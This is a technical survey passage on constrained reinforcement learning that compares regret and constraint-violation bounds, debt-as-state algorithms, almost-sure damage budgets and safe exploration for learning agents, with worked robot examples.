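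The constant can be enormous. The proof shows that the violation is zero or less once $T$ is large enough, and for shorter runs it falls back on the fact that the violation cannot exceed $T$. So the constant is essentially the length of the initial period in which the theorem rules out nothing. One of its terms is

$$\frac{t_{\text{mix}}^4\,t_{\text{hit}}^2\,S^3A}{C^2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $C$ is the margin by which some policy beats the limit. The mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$ is roughly how long the slowest policy takes to forget where it started, and $t_{\text{hit}}$ is one divided by the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. In the house with the slippery floor and a cost limit of 0.6, these are 7 and 10, and $C=0.5$. For this house, with two states and two actions, the term is about 15 million before any further constants.

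### Where the exponents come from

In a weakly communicating MDP, a policy can stay in one part of the state space forever, so the agent has to explore deliberately. To their knowledge, Chen and colleagues gave the first algorithms with valid proofs for this case. They report that two 2021 papers by Agarwal and colleagues claimed bounds for this case but appear to contain a mistake at the hardest step, controlling how much the agent's estimated values differ between states.

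The relevant quantity is the bias span. A state's bias is the total extra reward the agent collects by starting there, relative to its long-run average, and the span is the largest difference in bias between two states. In the slippery house example, each step in B earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. Under the stationary policy that spends 60% of its time in B, starting in B instead of A adds 2/3 to the total reward, so the span is 2/3.

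Chen and colleagues cut the run into episodes of $H$ steps. There are no resets, and each episode begins wherever the last one ended. For each episode, the agent solves a linear program to find the plan with the highest reward under any transition probabilities that are still plausible given its data. It plans as if the world ended after $H$ steps, which causes two kinds of loss:

- A policy's expected total over $H$ steps differs from $H$ times its long-run average by at most the bias span. Ignoring what comes after each episode therefore costs at most one span per episode, or order $T/H$ altogether.
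- A wrong transition probability matters in proportion to how much the values of the possible next states differ. Over $H$ steps they can differ by as much as $H$, and the resulting loss is of order $\sqrt{HT}$.

Longer episodes reduce the loss at the boundaries between episodes but increase the loss from estimation. The best compromise is an episode length of $H=T^{1/3}$, which makes both losses of order $T^{2/3}$.

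If the agent considers only plans whose values differ between states by at most twice the relevant span, the estimation loss drops to $\sqrt T$ whatever the episode length. Episodes of $\sqrt T$ steps then bring the total down to $\sqrt T$. Chen and colleagues prove this too, but the restriction makes the planning problem nonconvex, and no known algorithm solves it in time polynomial in its size. Constraints add to the difficulty because they may forbid travelling from a poor state to a good one. Without them, the best plan can always make that trip, so the good state's value exceeds the poor state's by at most the reward lost on the way.

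Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Sub-linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP*, extended the problem to state spaces too large to list. They assume that transition probabilities and rewards are linear in $d$ known features of the state and action, so their bounds depend on $d$ instead of the number of states. They too give a computationally inefficient algorithm whose total lost reward and total violation both grow like $\sqrt T$. Their efficient algorithm adds the constraint to the reward, weighted by a multiplier that it updates after each episode. It allows values to differ by up to $H$, and both totals grow like $T^{3/4}$.

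In May 2026, Yu, Baek and Lee improved the rate for efficient algorithms in this linear setting to $T^{2/3}$ by clipping. Their algorithm caps each estimated value at a set amount above the lowest one, where the amount depends on the bias spans. This keeps the differences between values small without making the planning problem harder, and it reduces the estimation loss to $\sqrt T$.

That left the multiplier as the bottleneck. It stays fixed during an episode, while the shortfall can grow by as much as $H$, and this delay adds a term of order $\sqrt{HT}$ in the proof. Updating the multiplier more often would also change the agent's planning reward and all its estimated values more often, but the proofs behind the best rates for unconstrained problems require those values to change slowly.

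The table lists the losses for each efficient algorithm and for the inefficient one by Chen and colleagues, showing only their dependence on $T$ and $H$.

| Algorithm | Cuts | Estimation | Multiplier | Best $H$ | Total | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, linear program | $T/H$ | $\sqrt{HT}$ | none | $T^{1/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | yes |
| Chen and colleagues, limited span | $T/H$ | $\sqrt T$ | none | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | no |
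| Ghosh and colleagues, multiplier | $T/H$ | $H\sqrt T$ | smaller | $T^{1/4}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | yes |
| Yu, Baek and Lee, clipping | $T/H$ | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt{HT}$ | $T^{1/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | yes |
| Yu, Bae and Lee, debt as state | $T/H$ | $\sqrt T$ | none | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | yes |

Some other bounds in this literature concern averages rather than the realised run. In their comparison of known rates, Yu, Bae and Lee note that a zero-violation result by Wei, Liu and Ying (2022) concerns the expected violation, and that a $\sqrt T$ bound by Satheesh and Aggarwal (2026) uses the average costs of the agent's successive policies instead of the costs it incurred. A posterior-sampling method by Provodin and colleagues (2024), which randomly draws an environment according to its plausibility given the data and plans for it, achieves a $\sqrt T$ bound for communicating MDPs, but on average over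 a prior distribution of environments.

### Making the debt part of the state

The last row of the table is the algorithm that Yu, Bae and Lee published in September 2026, the first efficient one to achieve $\sqrt T$ for both totals in weakly communicating MDPs with finitely many states. It has no multiplier. The agent keeps track of its cumulative violation $z$, which works like a debt, and treats it as part of the state. The algorithm works as follows:

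1. The debt starts at zero. At each step it rises by the shortfall $c_1-r_1(s_t,a_t)$, or falls if there is a surplus, and the agent rounds it to a grid with spacing $1/\sqrt T$.
2. A function called a Huber potential assigns a penalty $\Phi(z)$ to each level of debt. With $W=\sqrt T$ and $C$ the margin of a strictly feasible policy,

$$\Phi(z)=\begin{cases}0 & z\le0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{z^2}{CW} & 0<z\le W,\\[6pt] \dfrac2C\Big(z-\dfrac W2\Big) & z>W.\end{cases}$$

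3. When the debt goes from $z$ to $z'$, the agent receives the reshaped reward $r_0(s,a)+\Phi(z)-\Phi(z')$. Going further into debt costs it something, and paying debt back earns it something.
4. Before each episode of $\sqrt T$ steps, the agent plans backwards from the last step, over all combinations of state and debt. It uses its estimated transition probabilities and adds a bonus for state-action pairs that it has rarely tried, which makes the plan optimistic.
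5. For each level of debt, it clips the values so that they differ between states by at most a fixed amount. Then it follows the plan for one episode, updates its counts and plans again.

The slope of $\Phi$ acts as a multiplier. It rises from 0 to $2/C$ as the debt grows from 0 to $\sqrt T$, then stays constant. In the slippery house with a cost limit of 0.6, the margin is 0.5, so for $T=10{,}000$ the slope at debt $z$ is $4z/100$, which reaches the optimal multiplier of 1 at a debt of 25. A robot that already knew the transition probabilities would let its debt rise to about 25 and keep it there, for an average violation of 0.0025 per step over the run.

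State-augmented learning also increases the pressure to make up a shortfall as the shortfall grows, but its agent acts throughout an epoch as if that pressure would never change. Here, the plan accounts for how each step in B raises the debt and makes the next such step less attractive. The reshaped reward is a fixed function of state, debt and action, so the values change between episodes only because the estimates improve. Adding debt to the state gives the agent nothing extra to learn, because it can calculate the next debt exactly and every visit to a state-action pair improves the same estimate, whatever the debt.

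The potential enters the reward as a difference because differences telescope. Over a whole run, each $\Phi(z')$ cancels against the $\Phi(z)$ of the next step, and with $z_T$ for the final debt,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\text{reshaped reward}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_0(s_t,a_t)-\Phi(z_T).$$

Standard arguments for unconstrained learning show that the agent loses at most order $\sqrt T$ in reshaped reward, ignoring logarithms. It follows that

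$$\text{Regret}(T)+\Phi(z_T)\ \le\ O(\sqrt T).$$

The penalty is never negative, so this bounds the regret. To bound the violation, Yu, Bae and Lee use the exchange-rate inequality, which relies on strong duality. It shows that regret is at least $-\lambda^*z_T$ minus a term of order $\sqrt T$, so $\Phi(z_T)-\lambda^*z_T$ is at most of order $\sqrt T$. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ is at most $1/C$. Once the debt $z_T$ exceeds $\sqrt T$, the penalty rises by $2/C$ per unit of debt, so each further unit increases the difference by at least $1/C$. The debt is therefore at most of order $\sqrt T$.

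A purely quadratic penalty would make the second half of this argument easier but break the first half. Its slope is unbounded, so at a large debt a single step could change the reshaped reward by order $\sqrt T$.

### What the agent must know, and how it performed

Before it starts, the agent must know the number of steps $T$, the functions $r_0$ and $r_1$, the margin $C$, and the bias spans of an optimal stationary policy for both the reward and the requirement. Only the transition probabilities are unknown. The proof still holds with an overestimate of the spans or an underestimate of the margin, but the bound is larger.

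For the slippery house, with spans of 2/3 and a margin of 0.5, the explicit formula in the proof bounds the regret after a million steps at about 23 million, with 97% confidence. The regret cannot exceed 600,000 in that time even if the robot never receives any reward. The bound falls below this trivial limit only after about two billion steps. So an average of 0.001 after a million steps describes how the bound scales and does not predict how any particular robot will do.

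"Efficient" also needs some qualification, because the number of arithmetic operations grows like $S^2A\,T^{5/2}$. For eight states, two actions and a million steps, that is about $10^{17}$ operations.

Yu, Bae and Lee tested the algorithm on a problem of that size. The agent moves along a short chain of states and then starts again, and in the early states the action with the higher reward counts against the requirement. Over ten runs of 32,000 steps, regret and violation grew more slowly than the number of steps, and both were lower than under the clipping algorithm of May 2026. Under the efficient algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues, violation grew in proportion to the number of steps.

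For these runs they left the constant and the logarithm out of the exploration bonus and used a smaller clipping level than the theorem requires, so the experiment supports the algorithm's design more than the theorem. The algorithm still did well when they multiplied the bonus by 0.1 or 0.3. They do not report that it did well when they multiplied the bonus by 3 or 10, and the full theoretical bonus would be even larger.

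In this test, the linear program of Chen and colleagues earned more than the best feasible policy, and its violation grew in proportion to time. This is consistent with its $T^{2/3}$ guarantee. The program allows the plan to miss the limit by one bias span per episode, and for $T=32{,}000$ an episode has 7 steps. Episodes are longer when the planned run is longer, so the permitted violation per step falls as $T$ increases but stays constant within a run.

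### From a fixed horizon to probability one

An agent that kept using that linear program with 7-step episodes could fall short by the same amount per step forever. A bound that holds with high probability at a fixed $T$ therefore does not guarantee the sample-path constraint, which concerns the limit of an infinite run. The bound also allows a fixed probability of failure, which the sample-path constraint does not.

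A designer can get from one to the other by restarting the algorithm in stages. Stage $n$ lasts $n$ steps, and in it the designer runs Yu, Bae and Lee's algorithm with horizon $n$, a debt of zero and no data from earlier stages. Their bounds fail with probability at most $3\delta$, where the designer chooses $\delta$. Choosing $\delta=1/(n+1)^2$ in stage $n$ adds only logarithms to the bounds.

The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely many stages break their bounds, with probability one. After $n$ stages the run has about $n^2/2$ steps. The violations of the successful stages add up to at most order

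$$\sqrt1+\sqrt2+\dots+\sqrt n\ \approx\ \tfrac23\,n^{3/2},$$

and the failed stages contribute a fixed amount. Partway through the next stage, the agent can have added at most about $n$ more. Divided by $n^2/2$, all of this tends to zero. The run therefore meets the sample-path constraint, and by the same calculation for regret, its long-run average reward is at least $P^*$ with probability one. The state-augmented agent had a guaranteed gap of $\eta G^2/2$, and here there is none, even though the agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities.

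Stages of length $n$ are safe because each one is short compared with what came before. Learning theorists often double the length of each stage when they don't know $T$, but the theorem doesn't justify doing that here because it bounds the violation only at the end of a stage. With doubling, an agent could meet the bound every time and still break the requirement by falling short in the first half of every stage and making it up in the second, like the excursions in the counterexample to the published feasibility proof.

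If the $n$th stage has length $n$, the total violation after $T$ steps is of order $T^{3/4}$ rather than $\sqrt T$. Stages of length $n^2$ give $T^{2/3}$, the best this argument can do with stages that grow like a power of $n$. The proof appears to show more than the theorem states. Its inequalities also hold at the end of every episode within a stage, with another logarithm in the bound, and an episode is too short for the violation to grow much in between. If so, doubling the stage length works after all for this algorithm and keeps the rate at $\sqrt T$.

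Each stage starts in the state where the previous one ended, so the assumptions must hold from every state with the same constants. They do in a weakly communicating MDP. A strictly feasible policy has a recurrent class where it satisfies the constraint by at least the margin, and the agent can first travel to that class from any other state. The theorem assumes an optimal stationary policy that earns the same average from every state, so $P^*$ and the bias spans do not depend on the starting state either.

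The last assumption, that an optimal stationary policy exists, can fail. Chen and colleagues take it from Puterman's textbook, but there is no such policy in the two-state example of Yu, Baek and Lee, where the agent earns more the less often it switches. The September proof can be adapted, because it compares the agent with a single stationary policy and that policy need only be near-optimal. In the two-state example, a policy that switches with probability $\varepsilon$ earns about $\varepsilon$ less than the best value and has a bias span of order $1/\varepsilon$. The bound contains the square of the span, so the total loss is of order $\sqrt T/\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon T$. Choosing $\varepsilon=T^{-1/6}$ minimizes this order, giving $T^{5/6}$. The averages still converge, but after a million steps the loss per step is about 0.1, ignoring constants.

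### When only the opportunities are unknown

Some agents know how their actions move them but not what they will find. Neely (2024), in *Opportunistic Learning for Markov Decision Systems with Application to Smart Robots*, studies a robot that collects objects in a region of 20 cells and brings them home one at a time. Objects of varying value appear and disappear at random in every step. The robot sees all the current values before it acts, but it doesn't know their distribution. The general problem limits the long-run averages of several costs, and Neely calls it feasible if some way of acting satisfies all the limits almost surely.

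The full state includes the values of all the objects, so there can be infinitely many full states. Neely's algorithm depends only on the 40 basic states, which record where the robot is and whether it is carrying something. It runs a virtual system alongside the real one. In the virtual system, the algorithm can pick any basic state at each step, provided that in the long run it enters each state as often as it leaves it. Virtual queues enforce this balance and the limits on long-run averages.

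Neely proves that the virtual system comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after a time of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same scaling as a $\sqrt T$ bound. The real robot takes its actions from the virtual system, and Neely proves that in any given basic state its costs and transition probabilities match the virtual ones. Neely shows only in simulation that the real averages also match. In a million steps without cost limits, the virtual system earned 0.667 per step and the real robot 0.660. A strategy that Neely tuned by hand, with full knowledge of the distribution, earns 0.668. Under this strategy, the robot walks to the most remote cell, waits for an object worth more than about 12.7, and carries it home.

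### Learning in a simulator first

An agent that learns in a simulator violates nothing real while it learns, and the cost of learning is then the number of samples. Wei, Li and Yang assume a simulator that can return a random next state for any state and action on request, so the agent has no need to travel anywhere to try something. They ask how many samples it takes to find a policy that earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best feasible reward. Under relaxed feasibility the policy may miss its requirement by $\varepsilon$, and under strict feasibility it may not miss it at all. In both cases only the average over the policy's initial random draw counts, not each run. Up to logarithms, their algorithm needs

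$$\frac{SA(\tau+D)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ samples (relaxed)},\qquad \frac{SA(\tau+D)}{\varepsilon^2C^2}\ \text{ samples (strict)}.$$

Here $D$ bounds the bias spans of all deterministic stationary policies, $\tau$ bounds the expected time such a policy spends in transient states, and $C$ is again the margin. With 100 states, 5 actions, $\tau+D=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the relaxed version needs about 100 million samples, ignoring constant factors. With a margin of 0.1, the strict version needs 10 billion.

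The factor $1/C^2$ comes from the safety buffer. To be sure of meeting the requirement exactly, the algorithm has to aim slightly above the threshold. Raising the threshold can reduce the reward by up to about $1/C$ times the increase, so to lose no more than $\varepsilon$, the buffer can be only about $\varepsilon C$. The estimates then have to be accurate to within $\varepsilon C$ instead of $\varepsilon$, and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

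Wei, Li and Yang prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor. Even in weakly communicating MDPs, and even for algorithms that sample adaptively, strict feasibility takes at least order $SAD/(\varepsilon^2C^2)$ samples in the worst case. For MDPs of any structure, they prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound for strict feasibility, but only for algorithms that sample every state-action pair equally often. The upper bounds require a technical condition on how much the discounted values vary from step to step.

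The algorithm approximates the long-run average by solving a sequence of discounted problems on the estimated model. The discount factor $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that each policy's normalised discounted value differs from its long-run average by only a small fraction of $\varepsilon$. A designer who knows a bound on the bias spans can choose such a $\gamma$. In the relaxed example, $1-\gamma$ is about 0.00003.

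## Can later caution make up for earlier violations?

Suppose an agent works through 1,000 episodes, with a limit on the expected cost of each. Its expected cost is 0.2 above the limit in each of the first 500 episodes and 0.2 below it in each of the last 500. The cumulative violation is zero, because the later episodes cancel the earlier excesses. The positive violation, which counts only the excesses, is 100.

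An episode is a run of fixed length, after which the agent returns to a starting state and chooses a new policy. If $V_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over one episode and $d$ is the limit, the two totals after $T$ episodes are

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_c(\pi_t)-d\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V_c(\pi_t)-d\big]_+ .$$

Whether later caution can make up for earlier violations depends on what the constraint limits. An electricity bill depends only on total use, so a frugal week makes up for a wasteful one. A network operator who has promised a certain average delay can make up for slow days too. But if a robot injures someone in its first month, being careful in the second doesn't undo the injury.

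Agents that adjust multipliers as they run rely on later caution to offset earlier violations. The state-augmented patrol robot meets both requirements in the long run, but in half of its epochs it hardly visits $R_1$ and falls short there by about a third. Its positive violation for $R_1$ therefore grows by about 1/6 per epoch, reaching about 167 after 1,000 epochs, while its cumulative violation stays near 2. So an agent can satisfy the sample-path constraint while its positive violation grows in proportion to time.

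The reverse implication holds for repeated episodes. If positive violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the long-run average expected cost per episode is at or below the limit. If costs are also bounded, the chance differences between realised and expected costs average out to zero with probability one.

### Excesses that shrink on their own

Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, give an algorithm whose regret and positive violation both grow like $\sqrt T$, even if no policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. The agent estimates the cost of each action in each state and subtracts a bonus that shrinks as it gathers data. It considers only policies that meet the limit under these optimistic costs. With high probability, this set always includes every truly feasible policy.

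The agent may pick an infeasible policy, but its excess over the constraint can't be much larger than the remaining uncertainty about the costs and transitions that the policy encounters. Each visit reduces that uncertainty, so the excesses shrink like $1/\sqrt t$ and add up to order $\sqrt T$, without later episodes having to compensate for earlier ones. An earlier multiplier method for the same setting had a $\sqrt T$ bound, with a factor of one over the squared margin, under strict feasibility and a $T^{3/4}$ bound otherwise. It had no bound on positive violation.

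The constants are large. For episodes of 5 steps with 10 states, 2 actions and one constraint, the explicit bound on positive violation at 95% confidence exceeds the largest possible violation until about 3.2 million episodes. In simulations by Stradi and colleagues, the algorithm had much lower violation than two earlier methods and about the same regret as the better of them.

If the constraint can be met with room to spare, the agent can almost eliminate positive violation by aiming below the limit. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) uses a safety margin that shrinks like $t^{-1/6}$. Positive violation stays constant up to logarithms because the margin covers the estimation errors from some fixed episode onward, and the constant includes all earlier violations. However, the regret, which doesn't let good episodes make up for poor ones,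 is of order $T^{5/6}$. After a million episodes, that is 100,000 instead of the 1,000 of a $\sqrt T$ bound, ignoring constants.

Under all these totals, a policy can still offset a high cost at one step with low costs at other steps in the same episode. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) rules this out by limiting the mean cost at each step separately. It allows violations during exploration and bounds the total amount by which they exceed the limits.

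### No violation from the first episode

A stronger guarantee is that, with high probability, every policy the agent executes meets the limit in expectation. The agent has no data in its first episode, so it must start with a policy already known to be safe. This baseline policy might be a cautious hand-written controller that earns little reward.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, describe how an agent can explore from there. Say the limit is 10, the baseline costs at most 8 in expectation, and the agent wants to try a policy that might cost as much as 14. It draws one of the two at random before the episode and follows it throughout. The probability of drawing the baseline is

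$$\frac{14-10}{14-8}=\frac23,$$

which makes the expected cost at most $\tfrac23\cdot8+\tfrac13\cdot14=10$. As the agent learns more about the new policy, the bound of 14 falls and it can use the policy more often.

Researchers call this "zero violation", but the term describes the expected cost before the policy is drawn. In a third of these episodes, the agent follows a policy whose expected cost may be 14. Violations are again being offset, this time between possible runs instead of between early and late episodes. This hardly matters for an energy budget, but for injuries the guarantee is weaker than its name suggests.

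The baseline's margin largely determines the price. Let $C_0$ be the margin by which the baseline is known to beat the limit, and $C$ the largest margin any policy achieves. Earlier bounds on regret grew like $\sqrt T/C_0$ or worse. Zuo and Stradi reduce this to

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{C}+\frac1{C_0\,C}$$

by having the agent first search for a safer baseline. It compares an optimistic estimate of the largest achievable margin with a pessimistic estimate for the best candidate so far, and stops once the latter is at least half the former. With $C_0=0.01$, $C=0.1$ and a million episodes, the main term falls from 100,000 to 10,000 and the search adds 1,000, ignoring constants.

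Both terms are also provably unavoidable for any algorithm with this safety guarantee. The search term arises when an agent has two unfamiliar actions, one safe and one unsafe, and doesn't know which is which. The baseline's small margin has to cover the possible excess, so the agent can try these actions with a probability of only about $C_0/C$ per episode. It needs about $1/C^2$ trials to tell them apart, which takes about $1/(C_0C)$ episodes. The other term comes from an attractive action whose cost is either exactly at the limit or $1/\sqrt T$ above it. The agent can't tell which within $T$ episodes, so it has to keep mixing in something safer in both cases.

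In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) obtain the same kind of safety for agents with several competing objectives, under limits on either the total cost or the cost at each step. If the agent knows a safe policy but not its costs, it can estimate them cautiously and still avoid violations. If it knows neither, the guarantee is only that the total violation stays below a constant. Zuo and Stradi list an earlier algorithm of this type with a constant of order $1/C^4$, or 10,000 when the margin $C$ is 0.1.

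For continuous systems such as robots, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* keeps the expected cost of every episode within the limit. It randomly draws many models of the dynamics and uses only policies that meet a tighter limit on all of them. The guarantee holds if at least one model is close to reality, and the number of draws needed for this grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With both constants in the formula set to 1, a 95% chance of drawing such a model requires about 1,200 draws for four variables and about 200 million for twelve. Far fewer were enough in the paper's simulations and hardware tests.

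If these guarantees hold in every episode of an endless sequence, the long-run average cost also meets the limit, except on the small share of runs where they fail. The guarantees depend on the agent returning to a starting state after each episode, which doesn't happen on a single endless run.

### What does a tighter limit cost?

Sometimes only the final policy has to be safe. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) extends Wei, Li and Yang's comparison of relaxed and strict feasibility from simulators to agents that learn by acting in episodes. If the returned policy may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$, learning takes on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, which is no more than learning without a constraint takes. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, the agent has to plan with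 a tighter limit, and the number of episodes rises to the order of $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2C^2)$.

The ratio is $(H/C)^2$, so it depends on the margin per step, $C/H$. With a margin of 0.1 per step, certainty about the limit takes 100 times as many episodes.

A tightened limit also lowers the reward that the agent can earn. For expected costs, mixing gives a bound on the loss. If the limit falls by $\Delta$, the agent can follow the best policy for the old limit with probability $1-\Delta/C$ and a policy $\pi^\dagger$ with margin $C$ otherwise. This meets the new limit and loses at most

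$$\frac{\Delta}{C}\,\big(P^*-V_0(\pi^\dagger)\big).$$

The patrol robot's loss equals this bound, which is $2\Delta$. Once $\Delta$ exceeds the largest margin, no policy is feasible.

### Limits on what actually happens

A strict enough limit on an expectation can control what happens in a single run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to limit the probability that a robot ever enters an unsafe state during an episode. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and this probability may be at most 5%. The designer can ensure this by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps in the episode to 0.05, because the probability of at least one unsafe step can't be greater than the expected number of them.

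This can be very conservative. If a robot that fails spends 50 steps in unsafe states, the limit allows failures on only 0.1% of runs. It also doesn't carry over to an endless run. A long-run average of 0.05 unsafe steps per 1,000 means one unsafe step every 20,000 steps, so a robot that stayed at this average would almost surely enter an unsafe state eventually.

*Safety by Design* (2026) limits the realised cost directly in a bandit problem, where each round is a separate decision. In this problem, a larger action raises the average cost and makes the cost vary more. For example, suppose action $a$ has a normally distributed cost with mean $a$ and standard deviation $0.2a$, and the threshold is 1. A limit on the expected cost allows $a=1$, but the cost then exceeds the threshold half the time. To stay under the threshold in 99% of rounds, the agent has to choose $a$ no larger than about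 0.68. If reward is proportional to $a$, this gives about a third less reward than $a=1$.

### Keeping count of the damage

The strictest limits must hold on the realised run with probability one. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that may suffer at most $\Delta$ units of damage in total. In its example, going left earns a reward of 1 and causes 1 unit of damage, while going right ends the episode. If $\Delta = 5$, the agent should go left five times and then right, for a total reward of 5.

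No stationary policy can do this. If it goes left with any positive probability, it may go left six times, so the only feasible stationary policy goes right at once and earns nothing. Under a limit of 5 on the expected damage, the best stationary policy goes left with probability 5/6. It earns 5 on average but exceeds 5 units of damage in $(5/6)^6$, or about 33%, of episodes. Lowering the expected limit until only 5% of episodes exceed 5 units reduces the average reward to 1.54, whereas the policy that counts earns 5 and never exceeds 5 units.

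So the agent has to remember how much of the budget is left. Castellano and colleagues define the minimal budget $k_*(s,a)$ as the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain not to overspend. It satisfies

$$k_*(s,a)=\max_{s'}\Big[D(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k_*(s',a')\Big],$$

where the maximum runs over all states $s'$ that can follow, and $D$ is 1 if damage is possible on the way there and 0 otherwise. The agent assumes the worst luck and its own best response. Any policy that only takes actions with $k_*(s,a)$ within the remaining budget is feasible.

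Consider a robot that can reach its goal by a ramp or a corridor. The corridor always scratches it once. On the ramp, it slips with probability 1%, gets a scratch and lands back at the start. To find the minimal budgets, begin with zeros and apply the equation repeatedly:

| Round | Ramp | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

With a budget of 2, the robot may try the ramp once and take the corridor if it slips. With a budget of 1, it must take the corridor, even though the probability of two slips in a row is only 1 in 10,000. Without the corridor, the number for the ramp would rise forever, so no finite budget would be enough, although the expected damage is about 0.01.

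The equation has other solutions, since adding 1 to every entry (including the goal's) gives another. Castellano and colleagues prove that starting from zero leads to the smallest solution, which is the right one. With a budget of zero, the task is to identify the actions that can lead to damage. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) had already given a learning algorithm for that case.

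The equation depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on their probabilities, so the minimal budget is easy to learn unless the dangers are rare. If every possible outcome has probability at least $\mu$, learning the budget correctly with probability $1-\delta$ takes about $\tfrac1\mu\log(2S^2A/\delta)$ samples of each action in each state. For 100 states, 5 actions and $\delta=0.01$, that is about 1,600 samples when $\mu=0.01$, but 16 million when $\mu=10^{-6}$. The agent must collect these samples in a simulator or accept damage along the way.

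Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea to neural networks in *Sauté RL*. They add the remaining budget to the state and replace the normal cost with a large penalty $n$ whenever the budget is negative. Any standard learning algorithm can then train on the modified problem, and one policy can learn to handle many budgets.

The probability-one guarantee holds for an infinite penalty, which Sootla and colleagues approximate with a large finite one. In the ramp example with a budget of 1, if the ramp saves five minutes, the robot prefers the corridor only when the total penalty for overspending is equivalent to at least about 50,000 minutes. The method also allows violations during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), reduces them by adjusting the initial budget as training proceeds.

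A budget in the state doesn't by itself limit the cost of the realised run. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), the budget changes according to expected future costs. If bad luck takes the agent to a state where it must expect high costs, its budget rises to cover them. This guarantees a limit on expected total cost, and such a budget matches one that tracks realised costs only when nothing is random.

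### How hard is it to compute such policies?

When some costs are negative, it matters whether the budget applies only at the end or at every step. A car with a full 10-litre tank might need 12 litres to reach a station where it can buy 5 more. Its net use would be only 7 litres, but it would run out of fuel before reaching the station. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require the running total to stay within the budget at every step, with probability one.

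The best achievable reward can jump when the budget changes slightly. If the only action with any reward earns 10 and costs exactly 1, a budget of 1 allows a reward of 10, while a budget of 0.999 allows none. The loss from tightening the budget therefore has no bound like the one for expected costs. Finding the best policy is also NP-hard, since choosing which costs to incur is a form of the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit.

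Good approximations are possible, however. McMahan and Zhu round the running cost, which gives a policy that earns at least the best feasible reward but may slightly exceed the budget. In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) instead rounds the reward the agent still has to earn and minimizes the cost of earning it. The resulting policy stays within the budget and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best feasible reward.

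The running time is polynomial, of order $H^7S^5A/\varepsilon^3$ for rewards of at most 1. With 10 steps, 10 states, 2 actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about $2\times10^{15}$ operations. With two budgets, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard.

### Budgets for an agent that never stops

An agent that runs forever on a fixed total budget has a long-run average cost of zero, so it meets every positive limit on the average. But it can't have any continuing cost, such as the electricity it runs on. An agent can also have an average cost of zero and still eventually exceed any fixed budget, for example if it causes the same amount of damage at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on.

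*Sauté RL* avoids the first problem by discounting costs, but an agent can get around any discounted limit by delaying its costs. Unspent budget grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$ at each step, so after a long enough wait the agent can incur a cost of 1 at every step forever without exceeding the budget.

A budget that refills by $d$ at each step does control the average. If it starts at $B$ and never goes below zero, then on every run and at every $T$

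$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)\ \le\ d+\frac BT.$$

This implies the sample-path constraint and also caps the cumulative violation at $B$ throughout the run. McMahan and Zhu's framework allows such refills as negative costs, but their algorithms are for finite or discounted problems.

Sometimes this extra protection doesn't lower the long-run average reward. In the two rooms with an open door, the limit is 0.5 and each step in R and each move has a cost of 1. The policy of ever longer stays can be changed so that in round $k$ the agent starts with $k+2$ steps in L instead of $k$. This leaves enough room under the limit to offset the $k$ steps in R and both moves, so the cumulative cost never exceeds what is allowed, even with $B=0$, and the average reward still tends to 0.5.

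In the house with the slippery floor, the same protection is impossible. Each step in room B costs 1 and the limit is 0.6, so every such step uses 0.4 units of the budget. Suppose the budget is $B=4$ and the robot starts in room A. Whatever it does, it has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of spending the next twelve steps in room B and exceeding the budget. A larger budget only lengthens the streak needed to exceed it, so no policy can stay within a finite budget with probability one, even though simple policies meet the sample-path constraint by a wide margin.

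## What do long-run guarantees say about safe exploration by deployed agents?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unfamiliar environment without doing unacceptable harm. The agent has to try actions whose effects it doesn't know, and some of those effects may be permanent. A long-run guarantee limits the agent's average behavior over an endless run, and some guarantees hold even when the agent starts without knowing its environment. How much safety a guarantee provides depends mostly on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes.

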